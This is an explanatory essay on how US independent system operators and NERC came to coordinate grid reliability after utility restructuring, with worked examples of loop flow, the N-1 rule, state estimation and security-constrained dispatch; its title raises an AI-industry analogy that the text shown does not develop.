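# Independent system operators as coordinators of reliability among separated electricity firms, and whether AI could have a counterpart

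## How electric grids were coordinated before and after utilities were separated

An independent system operator (ISO) runs a high-voltage electricity grid that it does not own, on behalf of companies that do not control the ISO. Its staff decide which power plants produce and how much, watch the transmission lines for overloads, and prepare for equipment failures. The first American ISOs date from the late 1990s. Before then, a single vertically integrated utility in each area usually owned the power plants, the transmission lines and the local delivery network, and ran them together. Federal and state governments then opened the transmission lines to rival generators, and in some states utilities sold their plants. These reforms are usually called "restructuring."

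After restructuring, several firms shared an electric grid that one firm used to run, and someone still had to keep the whole grid stable. How the electricity industry reassigned that job is relevant to whether the firms that supply AI chips and data centers and the firms that train AI models on them could use a similar body to coordinate safety.

### Why a grid needs a coordinator

Power plants have to produce electricity at almost the same instant as customers use it. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs can save some of it for later, but they count as demand while they charge and as supply while they discharge. Operators monitor the balance between supply and demand through the frequency of the alternating current. In North America, the conventional generators on one grid all turn in step, producing current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). If customers draw more power than the plants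 are producing, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. Too much supply raises it. Large deviations can damage equipment, so plants have automatic protection that disconnects them, and in a shortage each disconnection makes the shortage worse.

The continental United States has three grids, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections, with little capacity to move power between them. Utilities in Florida and Minnesota are both in the Eastern interconnection, so they share a frequency, though they may never trade with each other. A company that produces too little for its own customers draws on other companies' generators, and a company that loses a big plant gets help from its neighbors before anyone asks for it. For that help to last, some plants must run below full output or stand ready to start,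 and operators call this spare capability reserves.

Transmission lines create a second kind of dependence. Power spreads over every available path between a plant and a customer, in proportions determined by physics rather than contracts. A sale between two utilities can therefore load the wires of a third that is not involved in the sale, an effect engineers call loop flow or parallel path flow. When a line fails, its power shifts to the remaining lines within a fraction of a second. If one of those overloads and disconnects too, the failure can spread across company boundaries faster than people can react.

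The standard defense is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any single major element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two identical lines run from a group of power plants to a city, and each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). Together they could deliver 2,000 MW, but if one fails, the other has to carry everything, so the operator limits the pair to about 1,000 MW. Half the capacity goes unused on an ordinary day, which looks wasteful to anyone who wants to sell power over the lines. The limit also changes with demand, maintenance and other flows, so somebody has to keep recalculating it with data from the whole area.

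*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into a 2003 power failure, lists seven concepts behind the industry's reliability standards. The first is balancing generation and demand continuously. Others concern voltage, the heating limits of lines and the stability of the system. Voltage depends on reactive power, a component of alternating current that delivers no usable energy and travels poorly over long distances. Operators therefore need to get it from plants near where it is needed, whoever owns them.

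### Coordination inside one company

For most of the 20th century, a department of the utility coordinated the grid. The economist Steve Cicala writes in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in U.S. Electricity Generation* that the country was divided into "power control areas", in each of which a single balancing authority ran the transmission system and decided which plants would operate. An integrated utility was often its area's balancing authority. Cicala counts 98 such areas in his data for 1999. Some belonged to investor-owned companies and others to cities, states, federal agencies or customer cooperatives, but nearly all the owners were integrated.

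Control-room staff started from the merit order, a ranking of plants from lowest to highest running cost, and worked up the list until output met demand. They routinely departed from the ranking, because a cheap plant might be down for maintenance, be behind a congested line, or take so long to start that a brief peak in demand did not justify the expense. The staff estimated costs from engineering data rather than bids because their employer owned the plants.

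The utility also made slower decisions internally. Staff scheduling repairs to a power plant could find out which lines the company planned to take out of service that month and avoid overlap. Each area had to have more installed capacity than its highest expected demand so that it could supply itself if the lines to its neighbors failed. When demand grew, one planning office could compare a new plant near the city with a new line to a plant farther away. Under cost-of-service regulation, a state commission set prices to cover a utility's approved costs plus a return on its investment, so customers paid for whichever option the commission accepted.

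This coordination stopped at the edge of the service territory. Utilities bought and sold power across their borders under two-party contracts, which the balancing authority scheduled separately from its own dispatch. These contracts miss some useful trades. Cicala, drawing on earlier work by Mansur and White, explains that a line's capacity limits the net flow over it. A sale from west to east may be impossible on a full line until someone arranges a sale from east to west that partly cancels it. Two companies negotiating by themselves have little way of knowing that another pair wants to trade in the opposite direction, but someone who sees all the trades at once can match the two sales.

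### Pools, and the blackout of 1965

Even while each utility kept its monopoly, it could reduce the reserve capacity it needed by cooperating with its neighbors. If three utilities each had a largest generator of 600 MW and operated alone, each would need 600 MW in reserve in case that generator failed, for a total of 1,800 MW. By sharing reserves, they would need only 600 MW among them, provided the lines connecting them could carry enough power and they accepted the risk of two generators failing at once.

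Utilities formed power pools as standing organizations to act on this arithmetic. Three utilities founded the Pennsylvania-New Jersey-Maryland Interconnection, or PJM, in 1927, according to Knowledge Problem's *Regional Transmission Organizations as Market Platforms I* (2025), an economist's history of the American power markets. PJM added more companies and came to dispatch their plants from one center. The New England Power Pool followed in 1971. Pools with central dispatch were called "tight" pools, while members of "loose" pools coordinated and traded but kept their own control rooms. Membership was voluntary, and the members were regulated monopolies that hardly competed with each other, so a company could share its plants and data without losing customers to a rival.

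On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut off power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and southeastern Ontario. It pushed utilities to cooperate further. Cicala traces the New York and New England pools to that event. The blackout also prompted the creation of regional reliability councils, in which utilities agreed on common practices for a wider area. The first was the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, set up in January 1966, according to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, a journal for power engineers.

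*Milestones*, a chronology from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's own standards body, records a 1967 bill in Congress that would have created a council on power coordination. The bill did not pass, but the prospect of legislation and a recommendation from the Federal Power Commission encouraged the utilities to act first. On June 1, 1968, they established NERC as the National Electric Reliability Council, with nine regional organizations under it. It later took its present name.

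For almost four decades, NERC could not force anyone to follow its rules. After New York City lost power in July 1977, Congress let the federal government propose voluntary standards, but the government never did. A separate utility committee wrote the operating guides until it merged into NERC in 1980. In 1987 NERC rewrote the guides as policies that separated what members "shall" do from what they "should" do, but members faced no penalty for ignoring a "shall". By 1992 NERC's board was asking for compliance to become mandatory. After two large western blackouts in 1996, some utilities in that region voluntarily signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain rules.

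In 1997 a Department of Energy task force and an independent panel appointed by NERC both concluded that the arrival of competition meant reliability rules needed the force of law. Large monopolies with similar obligations could expect each other to pay for precautions, but a generating company has less reason to expect this of its competitors. The rules stayed voluntary across the United States until June 2007, well after the industry had been restructured.

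### Opening the wires

Competition in generation began as a side effect of energy policy. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 required utilities to buy power from certain independent producers at what it would have cost the utilities to generate it themselves. In the 1980s manufacturers developed the combined-cycle gas turbine, which was smaller, more efficient and more flexible than the large coal and nuclear plants of the time. This weakened the case for leaving generation to large monopolies. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 then created a class of wholesale generators exempt from many of the rules that applied to traditional utilities.

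These newcomers could reach customers only over their competitors' lines. A utility that owned power plants earned more by selling its own power than by carrying someone else's, and it had many ways to refuse, delay or overcharge the newcomers. Pools helped little because their members were the same utilities.

On April 24, 1996, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, issued two orders meant to break this bottleneck. In Order 888 it required every utility under its jurisdiction that owned, controlled or operated interstate transmission to offer service to all comers on published, non-discriminatory terms. It also imposed "functional unbundling", under which a utility had to do three things:

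- take transmission service for its own wholesale trades under the same tariff as everybody else;
- state separate prices for generation, transmission and supporting services;
- rely on the same electronic information about the grid as its transmission customers.

Order 889 set up an information system called OASIS and barred a utility's power traders from getting privileged information from their colleagues who ran the transmission lines.

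Both orders left a utility's plants, wires and control room inside one company. During the proceeding, some commenters had urged FERC to make utilities sell their plants or to require regional independent operators. FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999) recounts that the commission preferred to start with the less intrusive remedy. It encouraged utilities to consider ISOs, set out eleven principles for judging proposals, and kept open the option of requiring ISOs later.

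The first operators came about in three ways. PJM, New England and New York built theirs on existing tight pools, mainly because Order 888 required such pools to have a single tariff for the whole system. State governments mandated the ones in California and Texas. The Midwest ISO formed without an existing pool or a government order, and it was not yet operating when FERC reviewed the field at the end of 1999. The three built on pools, half of this first group, inherited control rooms, staff and habits of cooperation that went back decades. The Midwest is therefore a better example for anyone founding a coordinator in an industry without such a history.

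### Order 2000

By 1999 FERC thought that the success of open access was straining the grid. It reported that power marketers, firms that trade electricity without necessarily owning plants, had sold 1.8 million megawatt-hours in the first quarter of 1995 and over 400 million in the first quarter of 1999, though the later figure counts some power several times because traders resold it to one another. Since August 1997 utilities had sold, or agreed to sell, about 50,000 MW of generating capacity, and another 30,000 MW was for sale, which together made up more than a tenth of the national total.

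Operators were meanwhile cancelling more trades to protect overloaded lines. They used the procedure for this over 300 times in 1998 and over 400 times in the first ten months of 1999. These counts are weak evidence of danger, because more trading leads to more cancellations even on a well-run grid. NERC also reported that transmission limits had not forced anyone to cut off firm customers in the stressed summer of 1998. More worryingly, NERC said the close coordination of new plants with new lines was "diminishing" as utilities sold their generation and independent companies built most of the new plants.

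The Midwest price spike of June 1998 showed what weak coordination could look like. In the last full week of that month, the wholesale price briefly reached $7,500 per megawatt-hour, against a summer average of about $40. FERC's staff blamed heat, storm damage, plant outages, congested lines, contract defaults and inexperience, and recommended better regional coordination of maintenance, planning and operation. Integrated utilities used to handle these tasks internally, though only within their own territories.

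FERC responded with Order 2000, issued on December 20, 1999. The order defined a regional transmission organization (RTO), in effect a system operator that meets a federal specification. Under the definition, reproduced in NARUC's *A Review of FERC Order 2000*, an RTO must be independent of every company that generates or markets power. Within its region, it alone runs the grid, keeps it reliable in the short term and provides transmission service.

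An RTO must have four characteristics. The first is independence from the companies that trade in its market. It must also cover a suitable region, since an operator with a small or scattered territory cannot see or manage the flows that matter. It needs operational authority over the transmission lines in its charge, whoever owns them. And it alone must answer for short-term reliability, so that in an emergency nobody has to work out who decides. On top of these come eight functions:

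1. administer a single transmission tariff for the region;
2. manage congestion, when traders want to send more power than the lines can carry;
3. deal with parallel path flows over neighboring systems;
4. act as provider of last resort for ancillary services, the reserves and other services that support delivery;
5. run one OASIS site and calculate independently how much transmission capacity is available;
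6. monitor the market for abuse of market power and for flaws in its design;
7. plan upgrades and additions to the transmission system;
8. coordinate with other regions.

Much of this list concerns fair trading. FERC's stated goal was efficient wholesale markets and the lowest possible price for reliable service, and it expected better reliability to be one of several benefits. The American system operator is thus a market institution that is also responsible for reliability. The two roles are hard to separate because the choice of which plants run determines both the cost of power and how heavily the lines are loaded.

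Joining an RTO was formally voluntary, but FERC applied some pressure. Utilities under its jurisdiction that were not already in an approved ISO had until October 15, 2000 to file a proposal for an RTO or explain what they had done toward joining one and what was preventing them. *Status of Bulk Power Transmission Systems*, from the federal energy statistics agency, reprints a summary that sorts FERC's tools into carrots, such as a higher permitted return on transmission investment, and sticks, such as making membership a condition for approval of a merger. The order did not prescribe a legal form, so both a non-profit ISO and a for-profit company that owned the lines could qualify, provided that the company was independent of the generators.

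Regional operators cover some parts of the United States but not others. In 2016 FERC's overview page, *Regional Transmission Organizations (RTO)/Independent System Operators (ISO)*, showed seven regions. Four were California, Texas (run by ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas), New York and New England. The other three were PJM, which had spread from the mid-Atlantic states into the Midwest; the Midwest operator (MISO), which had extended south in 2013; and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covered much of the Great Plains. Cicala shows that control areas switched overnight to an operator's market on 15 separate occasions between 1999 and 2012, by which time 60 of the 98 areas had switched. The share of national generating capacity dispatched this way rose from about 10% to roughly 60%. Utilities in the remaining areas, many of them in the Southeast and the West, continued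 to run their own control rooms.

### Joining an operator is different from separating ownership

Discussions of "deregulated" electricity often conflate two reforms. In the first, a utility joins a system operator, which takes control of the utility's transmission system and uses an auction to decide which plants run. The utility may still own all its plants and lines. The second separates generation from the wires by changing their ownership, or at least the corporate structure. It usually came with state laws that ended cost-of-service regulation for generation and let customers choose a supplier.

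FERC promoted the independent system operators, while state legislatures and commissions decided on utility ownership and retail competition. Texas was the main exception to FERC's role, because its grid lies within one state and largely outside FERC's authority. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had taken steps toward restructuring before 2000, but according to *Status of Bulk Power Transmission Systems*, most state initiatives did not require utilities to sell their power plants.

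State restructuring stalled after California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, and Cicala finds that utilities had completed most of their plant sales by 2001. The median control area joined an operator's market later, in 2005. Every state that passed restructuring legislation ended up with an operator's market, but more than half of the areas that joined one kept traditional cost-of-service regulation for their retail customers. Cicala's examples include Indiana, West Virginia and parts of Kentucky within PJM, most of the Midwest ISO, and all of SPP.

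A study that compares areas of the United States before and after they joined a system operator measures the effect of central coordination across company borders, in many cases among companies that remained integrated. It provides little evidence about what happens when plants and wires go to different owners. Similarly, if a state that broke up its utilities and had a system operator later had reliability trouble, either the breakup or the operator might be the cause. Another industry considering this model could have a coordinator without first breaking up its firms. Where firms are already separate, though, the electricity precedent strongly supports having one.

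The roles differ between the old arrangement and the two that exist side by side today:

| | Integrated utility before 1996 | Area with a system operator today | Area without one today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who operates the grid** | The utility's own control room, or a tight pool | The system operator | The utility's own control room, under an open-access tariff |
| **Who writes the reliability rules** | NERC and the regional councils, from 1968, as voluntary guides | NERC, with binding force since 2007 | NERC, with binding force since 2007 |
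| **Who supervises** | State commissions for retail prices, federal regulators for wholesale; no agency enforced the reliability guides | FERC for the operator and for NERC's rules (in Texas, the state commission for the market); states for retail service | FERC for transmission and for NERC's rules; states for retail service |
| **Who owns the assets** | The utility, both plants and lines | Utilities and other companies own the lines; utilities, independent producers or both own the plants | Mostly the utility, with some independent plants |

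## Theory: what separation loses and what an independent operator can restore

When one company owns both the power plants and the wires, its departments settle between themselves what separate companies have to settle by trade or contract. Transaction-cost economics studies when each arrangement works better. It began with a 1937 article by the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a firm does a job itself when this costs less than using the market, including the costs of finding a partner, bargaining and enforcing the deal. *From Monopoly to Markets* (Olson 1998), a primer for state utility regulators, describes a refinement by Oliver Williamson, in which long-term contracts replace markets, and then a single firm replaces contracts, as assets become more specialized to one use or one partner.

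### The case for keeping plants and wires together

Electricity assets are extremely specialized. A power plant cannot move to a better-paying region, and a transmission line has no other use. In *Markets for Power*, an early book on electricity deregulation, Joskow and Schmalensee (1983) argued that reformers were neglecting the transmission system. They warned that discussions ignoring it would almost certainly reach the wrong conclusion about how to organize the industry (quoted in Hogan 2025, *Electricity Markets*). They advised against total deregulation and urged caution even about a partial version.

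Michaels (2006), in *Vertical Integration and the Restructuring of the U.S. Electricity Industry*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a fuller defense of integrated utilities. It starts with the hold-up problem. Suppose a plant costs $500 million to build and $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, and the only company with a line to it promises to pay $60 per MWh. Once the plant is built, the line's owner can cut its offer to $31. The plant's owner will still accept, because a closed plant earns nothing. An investor who expects this will not build. The plant's owner can also demand an extreme price when refusing to run would black out a city. If one company owns both the plant and the line, neither threat arises.

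A contract could fix the price in advance, but it would also have to cover when the grid will need power from the plant, how much it will need, and what happens after each possible equipment failure. Michaels points out that a utility can sue a generator that exploits a gap in the contract, and that the result will depend on how a court reads a complicated document. A lawsuit is also far too slow to prevent a blackout.

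The argument about investment is similar. A new line can replace a new plant, but a new plant may also need a new line to reach its customers. Each addition changes the value of everything already on the grid. According to Michaels, a company that owns most of the grid is the most likely to understand these interactions and invest accordingly. The Cato Institute has similarly described joint ownership as an effective solution to the operational side effects that independent generators impose on the transmission system.

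Integration has drawbacks too. Regulated monopolies have little incentive to save money, and they can use their control of the wires to hinder competitors. In *Otter Tail Power v. U.S.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a utility had broken antitrust law by refusing to carry cheaper power to towns that wanted to supply themselves. Olson also argues that an open grid addresses the hold-up problem, because a plant that can reach many buyers does not depend on any one of them. Michaels grants that electricity is a uniform product that can trade on a central exchange, and that markets for it are more workable than they used to be. But he objects that the reformers counted the gains from markets and left out what integration had provided.

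Both sides therefore accept that somebody has to coordinate plants and wires. They disagree about whether a body that owns neither can do it.

### A grid with three nodes

A small example shows what such a body would need to know. Three identical lines join nodes A, B and C. All three nodes have power plants, and all the customers are at C. The line between A and B can carry up to 100 megawatts (MW), while the other two have spare capacity.

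Power from A can reach C directly, over one line, or through B, over two. *Lessons from the History of Independent System Operators in the Energy Sector* (Pollitt, 2011) explains that electricity divides among parallel paths in inverse proportion to their resistance. (For alternating current, the exact term is impedance.) The path through B has twice the resistance of the direct one, so one-third of A's output goes through B and two-thirds goes straight to C.

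Power from B splits the same way, with one-third going through A. This third crosses the A–B line in the opposite direction, so it cancels some of A's flow:

flow from A to B = (A's output − B's output) / 3

The 100 MW limit means A's output can exceed B's by at most 300 MW. A can send up to 300 MW when B's plant is off, and up to 600 MW when B sends 300 MW.

| Output at A (MW) | Output at B (MW) | Flow A to B | Flow A to C | Flow B to C |
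|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 600 | 0 | 200, over the limit | 400 | 200 |
| 600 | 300 | 100 | 500 | 400 |

Traditional contracts ignored this. They followed a convention, defined in Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Contract Path*, in which the parties to a sale presume that the power takes the most direct route between them, regardless of where it actually flows. A seller at A would reserve space on the A–C line and pay its owner, while the owners of the other two lines would get nothing for the loop flow.

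Prices make the problem worse. Suppose customers at C need 1,000 MW. Plants at A can produce 700 MW at $20 per MWh, a plant at B can produce 300 MW at $100, and plants at C produce at $80. A buyer at C has no reason to deal with B, whose power costs more than the local supply. Without B, however, A can send only 300 MW, so C has to produce the other 700 MW, and the total cost is $62,000 an hour. If B runs at full output, A can send 600 MW and C needs to produce only 100 MW, which lowers the total to $50,000 an hour even though B is the most expensive plant.

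Each megawatt from B replaces two at C, one directly and one by making room for another megawatt from A. That makes it worth $140 to the system (two times $80, minus the $20 that A's extra megawatt costs). Neither the A–C traders nor the B–C traders can work this out from their own deal.

In a three-node grid, A's owner could discover the effect and pay B to run. Real grids have thousands of nodes, and the fractions change whenever a line goes out of service. Hogan reports that PJM recalculates prices every five minutes for over 12,000 locations. Only a body that sees the whole grid can do this, and the same is true of the offsetting trades that Cicala describes.

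If B's plant fails while A is sending 600 MW, the flow on the A–B line jumps from 100 to 200 MW. A's safe output therefore depends on the condition of a plant that belongs to another company and appears nowhere in A's contracts. An operator applying the N-1 rule would have to allow for this failure in advance, so it would set lower limits than those in the table.

### Why each firm leaves reliability to the others

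Even firms that understood every flow would have a reason to spend too little on safety. Everyone connected to a grid benefits when it stays up, including firms that paid nothing to keep it up. Suppose ten equal firms share a grid, and each can take a precaution that costs it $4 million and reduces expected blackout losses by $10 million, spread evenly over all ten. If they all take it, each firm spends $4 million and avoids $10 million in losses. But a firm that skips the precaution saves $4 million and gives up only $1 million. Each firm therefore does better by skipping it, whatever the others do, even though they are all worse off if everyone skips it than if everyone takes it.

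Common ownership of plants and wires does not solve this problem by itself, because only a company that owned the entire interconnection would bear all the losses, and no American utility ever came close to owning one. Cost-of-service regulation did make precautions cheaper for the utilities' shareholders. Separation replaces some of these utilities with more firms that compete with each other, and each firm gets a smaller share of the benefit from precautions and has no guarantee of recovering their cost.

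An operator can deal with part of the problem by buying reserves itself and charging all users. It can also use prices, which Hogan aims to design so that each firm's most profitable choice is also the best one for the system. The Texas operator has applied a version of this since 2014, paying generators more as reserves run low.

Prices work less well for precautions that an operator cannot easily measure, such as trimming trees near a line or training control-room staff. If a company neglects these jobs, the failure may come years later, and much of the damage may fall on other companies' customers. These precautions therefore need binding rules and inspections as well as a market.

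### Should the operator also run the market?

When Americans designed the first system operators in the mid-1990s, they disagreed about whether the grid's operator should also run the spot market, where power trades for delivery within the next day or the next few minutes. California separated the two jobs, with a Power Exchange for day-ahead trading and an ISO for the grid.

A split has some advantages. A monopoly with fewer tasks is easier to supervise, and traders may distrust a body that both sets prices and can change which plants run. Separate exchanges can also compete to offer better products.

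William Hogan, a Harvard economist who has consulted for several system operators and many power companies, called this the "separation fallacy." He argued in *A Wholesale Pool Spot Market Must Be Administered by the Independent System Operator* (1995) that whoever controls the grid must control at least the final adjustments to plant output. Changing that output is the main, and sometimes the only, way to change the flow on a line. Hogan warned that splitting the two jobs would raise costs, create hidden subsidies and require more regulation.

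The three-node grid shows why. An exchange that ignored the network would buy the cheapest 1,000 MW, 700 from A and 300 from C. This would put 233 MW on a line that can carry 100, so the operator would have to intervene. It could cut A to 300 MW and raise C to 700 MW, adding $24,000 an hour to the cost of production. Or it could start B's plant and cut A by only 100 MW, adding $12,000 an hour. To find the cheaper option, the operator needs price offers from the plants, and once it collects offers and picks the best combination, it is running a spot market. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Perspective* (1996) also concluded that an operator that wants to balance the grid at least cost has to solicit hourly offers from generators.

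If the operator compensates A for the sales it cancels, it can also create a hidden subsidy. A's owner can then profit by selling power that the line could never have carried, and all the other users pay for it.

Pollitt offers evidence for the opposing view. European exchanges such as APX and Belpex, which the local grid operators did not run, greatly increased trade across borders. In Britain, National Grid operated the system without running a day-ahead market, and its operating costs were about half of PJM's. The cost comparison is weak evidence because National Grid did less than PJM and others paid for the exchanges.

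Timing accounts for much of the disagreement. A separate exchange can handle trades made a day or a year ahead if the operator can adjust the results. In the last minutes before delivery, Hogan's argument is hard to refute, because choosing plants and managing lines are then the same decision. Schmalensee (2019), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Traditional Arrangements for Electricity Supply*, notes that all the American wholesale markets have moved toward prices that vary by location, as Hogan wanted, and that a study of California's move found considerable benefits.

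### Should the operator own the wires?

The second design dispute concerns the transmission lines. FERC's Order 2000 left the question open, while other countries made different choices. Pollitt, writing for the British water regulator when it was considering a similar body for water, lists five models:

| Model | Who runs the grid | Who owns the wires | Example in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent transmission system operator | A company with no generation or retail business | The same company | National Grid in England and Wales |
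| Legally unbundled operator | A legally separate subsidiary of a power company | The same subsidiary | RTE in France, owned by EDF |
| Independent system operator | A body with no wires or plants | Other companies, which may also own plants | PJM |
| Independent operator with independent wires | A body with no wires or plants | Separate companies with no plants | Chile and Argentina |
| Vertically integrated utility | The utility | The utility | Traditional European utilities |

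In practice, most reformers must choose between the first model and the third. An operator that owns its wires can plan, build and run them together. It also has enough money at stake to respond to financial incentives. Britain's regulator rewarded or penalized National Grid for its performance as system operator, with results ranging from a £48 million gain to a £15 million loss. Pollitt reports that the company was very successful at reducing congestion, mostly by making better use of its existing lines. American ISOs are non-profits with few assets, so no regulator could fine one anywhere near the cost of a major blackout.

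Separating ownership from operation also creates a new boundary to manage. The operator wants as much power as possible to flow, while the owners want to spend less on maintenance. Each side holds information that the other needs, and in an emergency their staff must already know who gives the orders. Pollitt says these problems are solvable in theory, though regulators find it hard to set the incentives precisely enough. He cites Joskow among those who prefer operators that own their wires.

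The ISO has a political advantage because it can cover several companies' territories without forcing any of them to sell their lines. American utilities would need approval from state regulators to merge their lines into one interstate company, and it is easier to get approval for handing over control. Joskow concedes that ISOs can unify areas that wire-owning companies might never combine. In the three-node grid, seeing the whole area matters more than owning the lines.

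An owner may also be biased toward construction. If regulators let it earn a return on what it builds, it has reason to prefer a bigger A–B line to a cheap contract with the plant at B. An ISO has reason to demand more reliability because others pay for it. Hogan considers ownership secondary. He would accept an operator that stood alone or belonged to a larger transmission company, as long as it combined grid control with locational prices. Britain, once the best-known example of a grid owner also operating the system, has since moved system operation from National Grid to a separate public body.

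### Existing assets and new ones

Pollitt concludes that ISOs have a good record of managing the network in the short term but are weaker at encouraging the right long-term investment. Theory gives several reasons to expect this. The operator makes dispatch decisions all day, with current data and authority over the equipment, and can correct a mistake within minutes. A transmission line lasts for decades, and the decision to build it depends on guesses about demand and what other companies will build.

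A new line can even reduce how much power the grid can deliver. Suppose the A–B line did not exist and A could send C up to 500 MW over the A–C line. If someone built the A–B line, with its limit of 100 MW, A could send only 300 MW unless B was also running. The owner of an expensive plant at C would benefit, because less power from A could reach C. Blumsack (2006), a doctoral thesis, finds that investors can profit from lines that cause congestion, even under a system of financial rights meant to reward useful lines. But if the A–C line failed, the new line would let A still send 100 MW through B. Somebody has to weigh the congestion against the backup, and the market price of power does not include the value of the backup to everyone on the grid.

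Useful lines also have trouble paying for themselves. An investor who relies on the price difference between two places loses that revenue if the line is big enough to eliminate the difference. Pollitt cites an estimate that locational price differences would recover only about 25% of a network's costs. Regulators have to collect the rest through charges, so they must decide which lines to fund. In a region with several states, each regulator answers to its own residents and may block a line that mainly helps neighboring states.

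Power plants have a related problem, which economists call "missing money." Operators cap prices to prevent generators from exploiting shortages, but plants that rarely run rely partly on high prices during shortages to cover their costs. Most American operators now supplement energy sales with capacity payments, based on an administrative estimate of how much capacity the region needs. Schmalensee concludes that it is hard to argue that restructuring made investment in generation more efficient.

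Schmalensee and Joskow had expected something like this in 1983. Schmalensee recalls that in their book they readily accepted spot markets for existing plants, but doubted that such markets would produce the right new ones and argued for long-term contracts instead. He is judging his own forecast, so this is not independent confirmation. He also admits that they paid almost no attention to how short-term markets should be designed, which turned out to be much harder than the reformers expected. Both kinds of coordination are hard for an operator to restore, but coordinating existing assets is easier than coordinating investment.

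The first half of this prediction, that an operator restores short-term coordination, would be wrong if areas that joined one did not use their existing plants more cheaply than similar areas that stayed out, or did so only by running the grid closer to failure. The second half would be wrong if operators' regions added suitable plants and lines as promptly and cheaply as integrated utilities did. If both built badly, the cause might be slow permits or poor forecasts, which have little to do with separation.

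A region in a restructured American market could neglect investment for years before anyone noticed. Schmalensee notes that these markets generally started with more plants than they needed, and that demand then grew slowly. Large blackouts would be a more direct measure of reliability, but he considers them too rare for statistical analysis, so the main evidence on reliability comes from investigations of individual failures.

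## How a system operator keeps the grid stable from day to day

A system operator begins preparing for each day months ahead, when the owners of plants and lines ask to take equipment out of service for repairs. On the day itself, its computers recalculate the condition of the grid every few minutes and send new instructions to the plants.

A grid with two regions is enough to show most of the steps. Customers in the east use 1,000 megawatts (MW). Western plants produce power for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and eastern plants for $60. Two equal lines join the regions, and each can carry 600 MW.

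### Before the day begins

The system operator coordinates when power plants and transmission lines go out of service for maintenance. The owner of a line may want to replace insulators in the same week that the owner of an eastern plant wants to overhaul a turbine. Either job might be harmless alone, but together they could leave the east short of power. An integrated utility could notice the conflict itself. Separate owners send their plans to the system operator, which studies them together and can make one owner wait. NERC has a standard on outage coordination, as well as standards on planning the next day's operations and collecting the data needed for that planning.

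The operator also forecasts demand hour by hour, mainly from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. It needs the forecast a day ahead because many large plants take hours to start. Commitment is the choice of which plants will be running. Dispatch sets the output of the running plants. FERC's *2024 Energy Primer* (2024) describes the aim of commitment as having just enough capacity for reliability.

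The operator has to consider the whole day when it decides which plants to commit. Suppose one plant costs $20,000 to start and then $50 per MWh to run, while another costs nothing to start and $80 per MWh to run. If the grid needs 100 MW for four hours, the first plant costs $40,000 and the second $32,000. If it needs the same amount for ten hours, the first costs $70,000 and the second $80,000.

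In most American markets, owners submit these costs the day before, along with limits such as a minimum running time. The operator's software then searches for the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading the lines. Buyers sometimes purchase less than they will need, so staff compare the result with their own forecast and can order more plants to start.

### Working out what the grid is doing

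During the day, meters at power plants and substations send readings of flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds, a stream of data called telemetry. A utility also needs readings from neighboring systems, because a failure there can overload its own lines. The ISO/RTO Council (2005) says in *The Value of Independent Regional Grid Operators* that most utilities used to monitor only their own territory, although many of the most heavily loaded points were near the borders between them. The council represents the system operators and was arguing for them, but its account fits what the theory predicts.

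NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a standard for control rooms, now requires companies that run transmission lines to obtain any outside data they need to judge their own limits. Their control centers must have backup data links over separate routes. Staff must test the backups at least every 90 days and start repairs within two hours if a test fails. NERC also requires a separate monitor that warns regional control room staff when the alarm system stops working.

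System operators have a growing list of equipment to watch. A FERC document published in February 2026 concerns NERC's proposal to revise its data standards and define "distributed energy resources", a category that includes small generators and batteries on local networks (Federal Register, 2026).

Telemetry is imperfect. Meters drift or fail, and some readings arrive late. At a substation where one line brings power in and two take it out, the incoming meter might read 300 MW while the outgoing ones read 190 and 130, a total of 320. Power cannot appear from nowhere, so at least one reading is wrong. A program called a state estimator looks for the flows and voltages that obey the laws of physics and come closest to the readings. A common method is to minimize this quantity:

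sum over all meters of (reading − estimate)² / (typical error of the meter)²

If the three meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is about 307 MW coming in, with 183 and 123 going out (the figures do not quite add up because of rounding). The software gives less weight to less accurate meters. It can also discard a reading that differs greatly from the rest, and estimate flows where there is no meter. But it needs a correct map of which lines are in service, or it may find no answer or produce a misleading one.

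The next program, contingency analysis, starts from this estimate and simulates the failure of each major line and plant in turn. For the loss of a line, it calculates

flow on a surviving line = its present flow + (share that shifts to it × flow on the lost line)

If only two lines carry the power and one fails, all of its flow shifts to the other. Suppose each line carries 350 MW and has a limit of 600 MW. Losing one would put 700 MW on the other, so the operator has to reduce the flow immediately, even though no equipment has failed and both lines are well within their limits. On a real grid, each remaining line picks up only a fraction of the lost flow, and the program may test thousands of possible failures.

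NERC requires a full check of the grid, called a real-time assessment, at least once every 30 minutes. According to NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-Time Assessments* (2017), staff use it to judge risks from conditions such as demand, plant output, the layout of the grid and the status of automatic protection schemes. Large control rooms usually run contingency analysis every few minutes.

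### The price of the N-1 rule

Most American operators send plants new output targets every five minutes. In the two-region grid, the software would solve a short problem, where W is western output and E is eastern output:

minimize 20W + 60E, subject to W + E = 1,000 and W ≤ 600

The last condition is the N-1 limit from the contingency analysis, which is 600 MW, half of the 1,200 MW that the two lines could carry together. Engineers call scheduling generation within such limits security-constrained dispatch.

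| | Western output | Eastern output | Cost per hour | Flow on the remaining line if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignoring the N-1 rule** | 1,000 MW | 0 MW | $20,000 | 1,000 MW, far over the limit |
| **Following the N-1 rule** | 600 MW | 400 MW | $36,000 | 600 MW, at the limit |

The extra $16,000 an hour buys security. Without it, if one line failed, the other would overload and its protective equipment would disconnect it. With no plants running, the east would then lose all its power.

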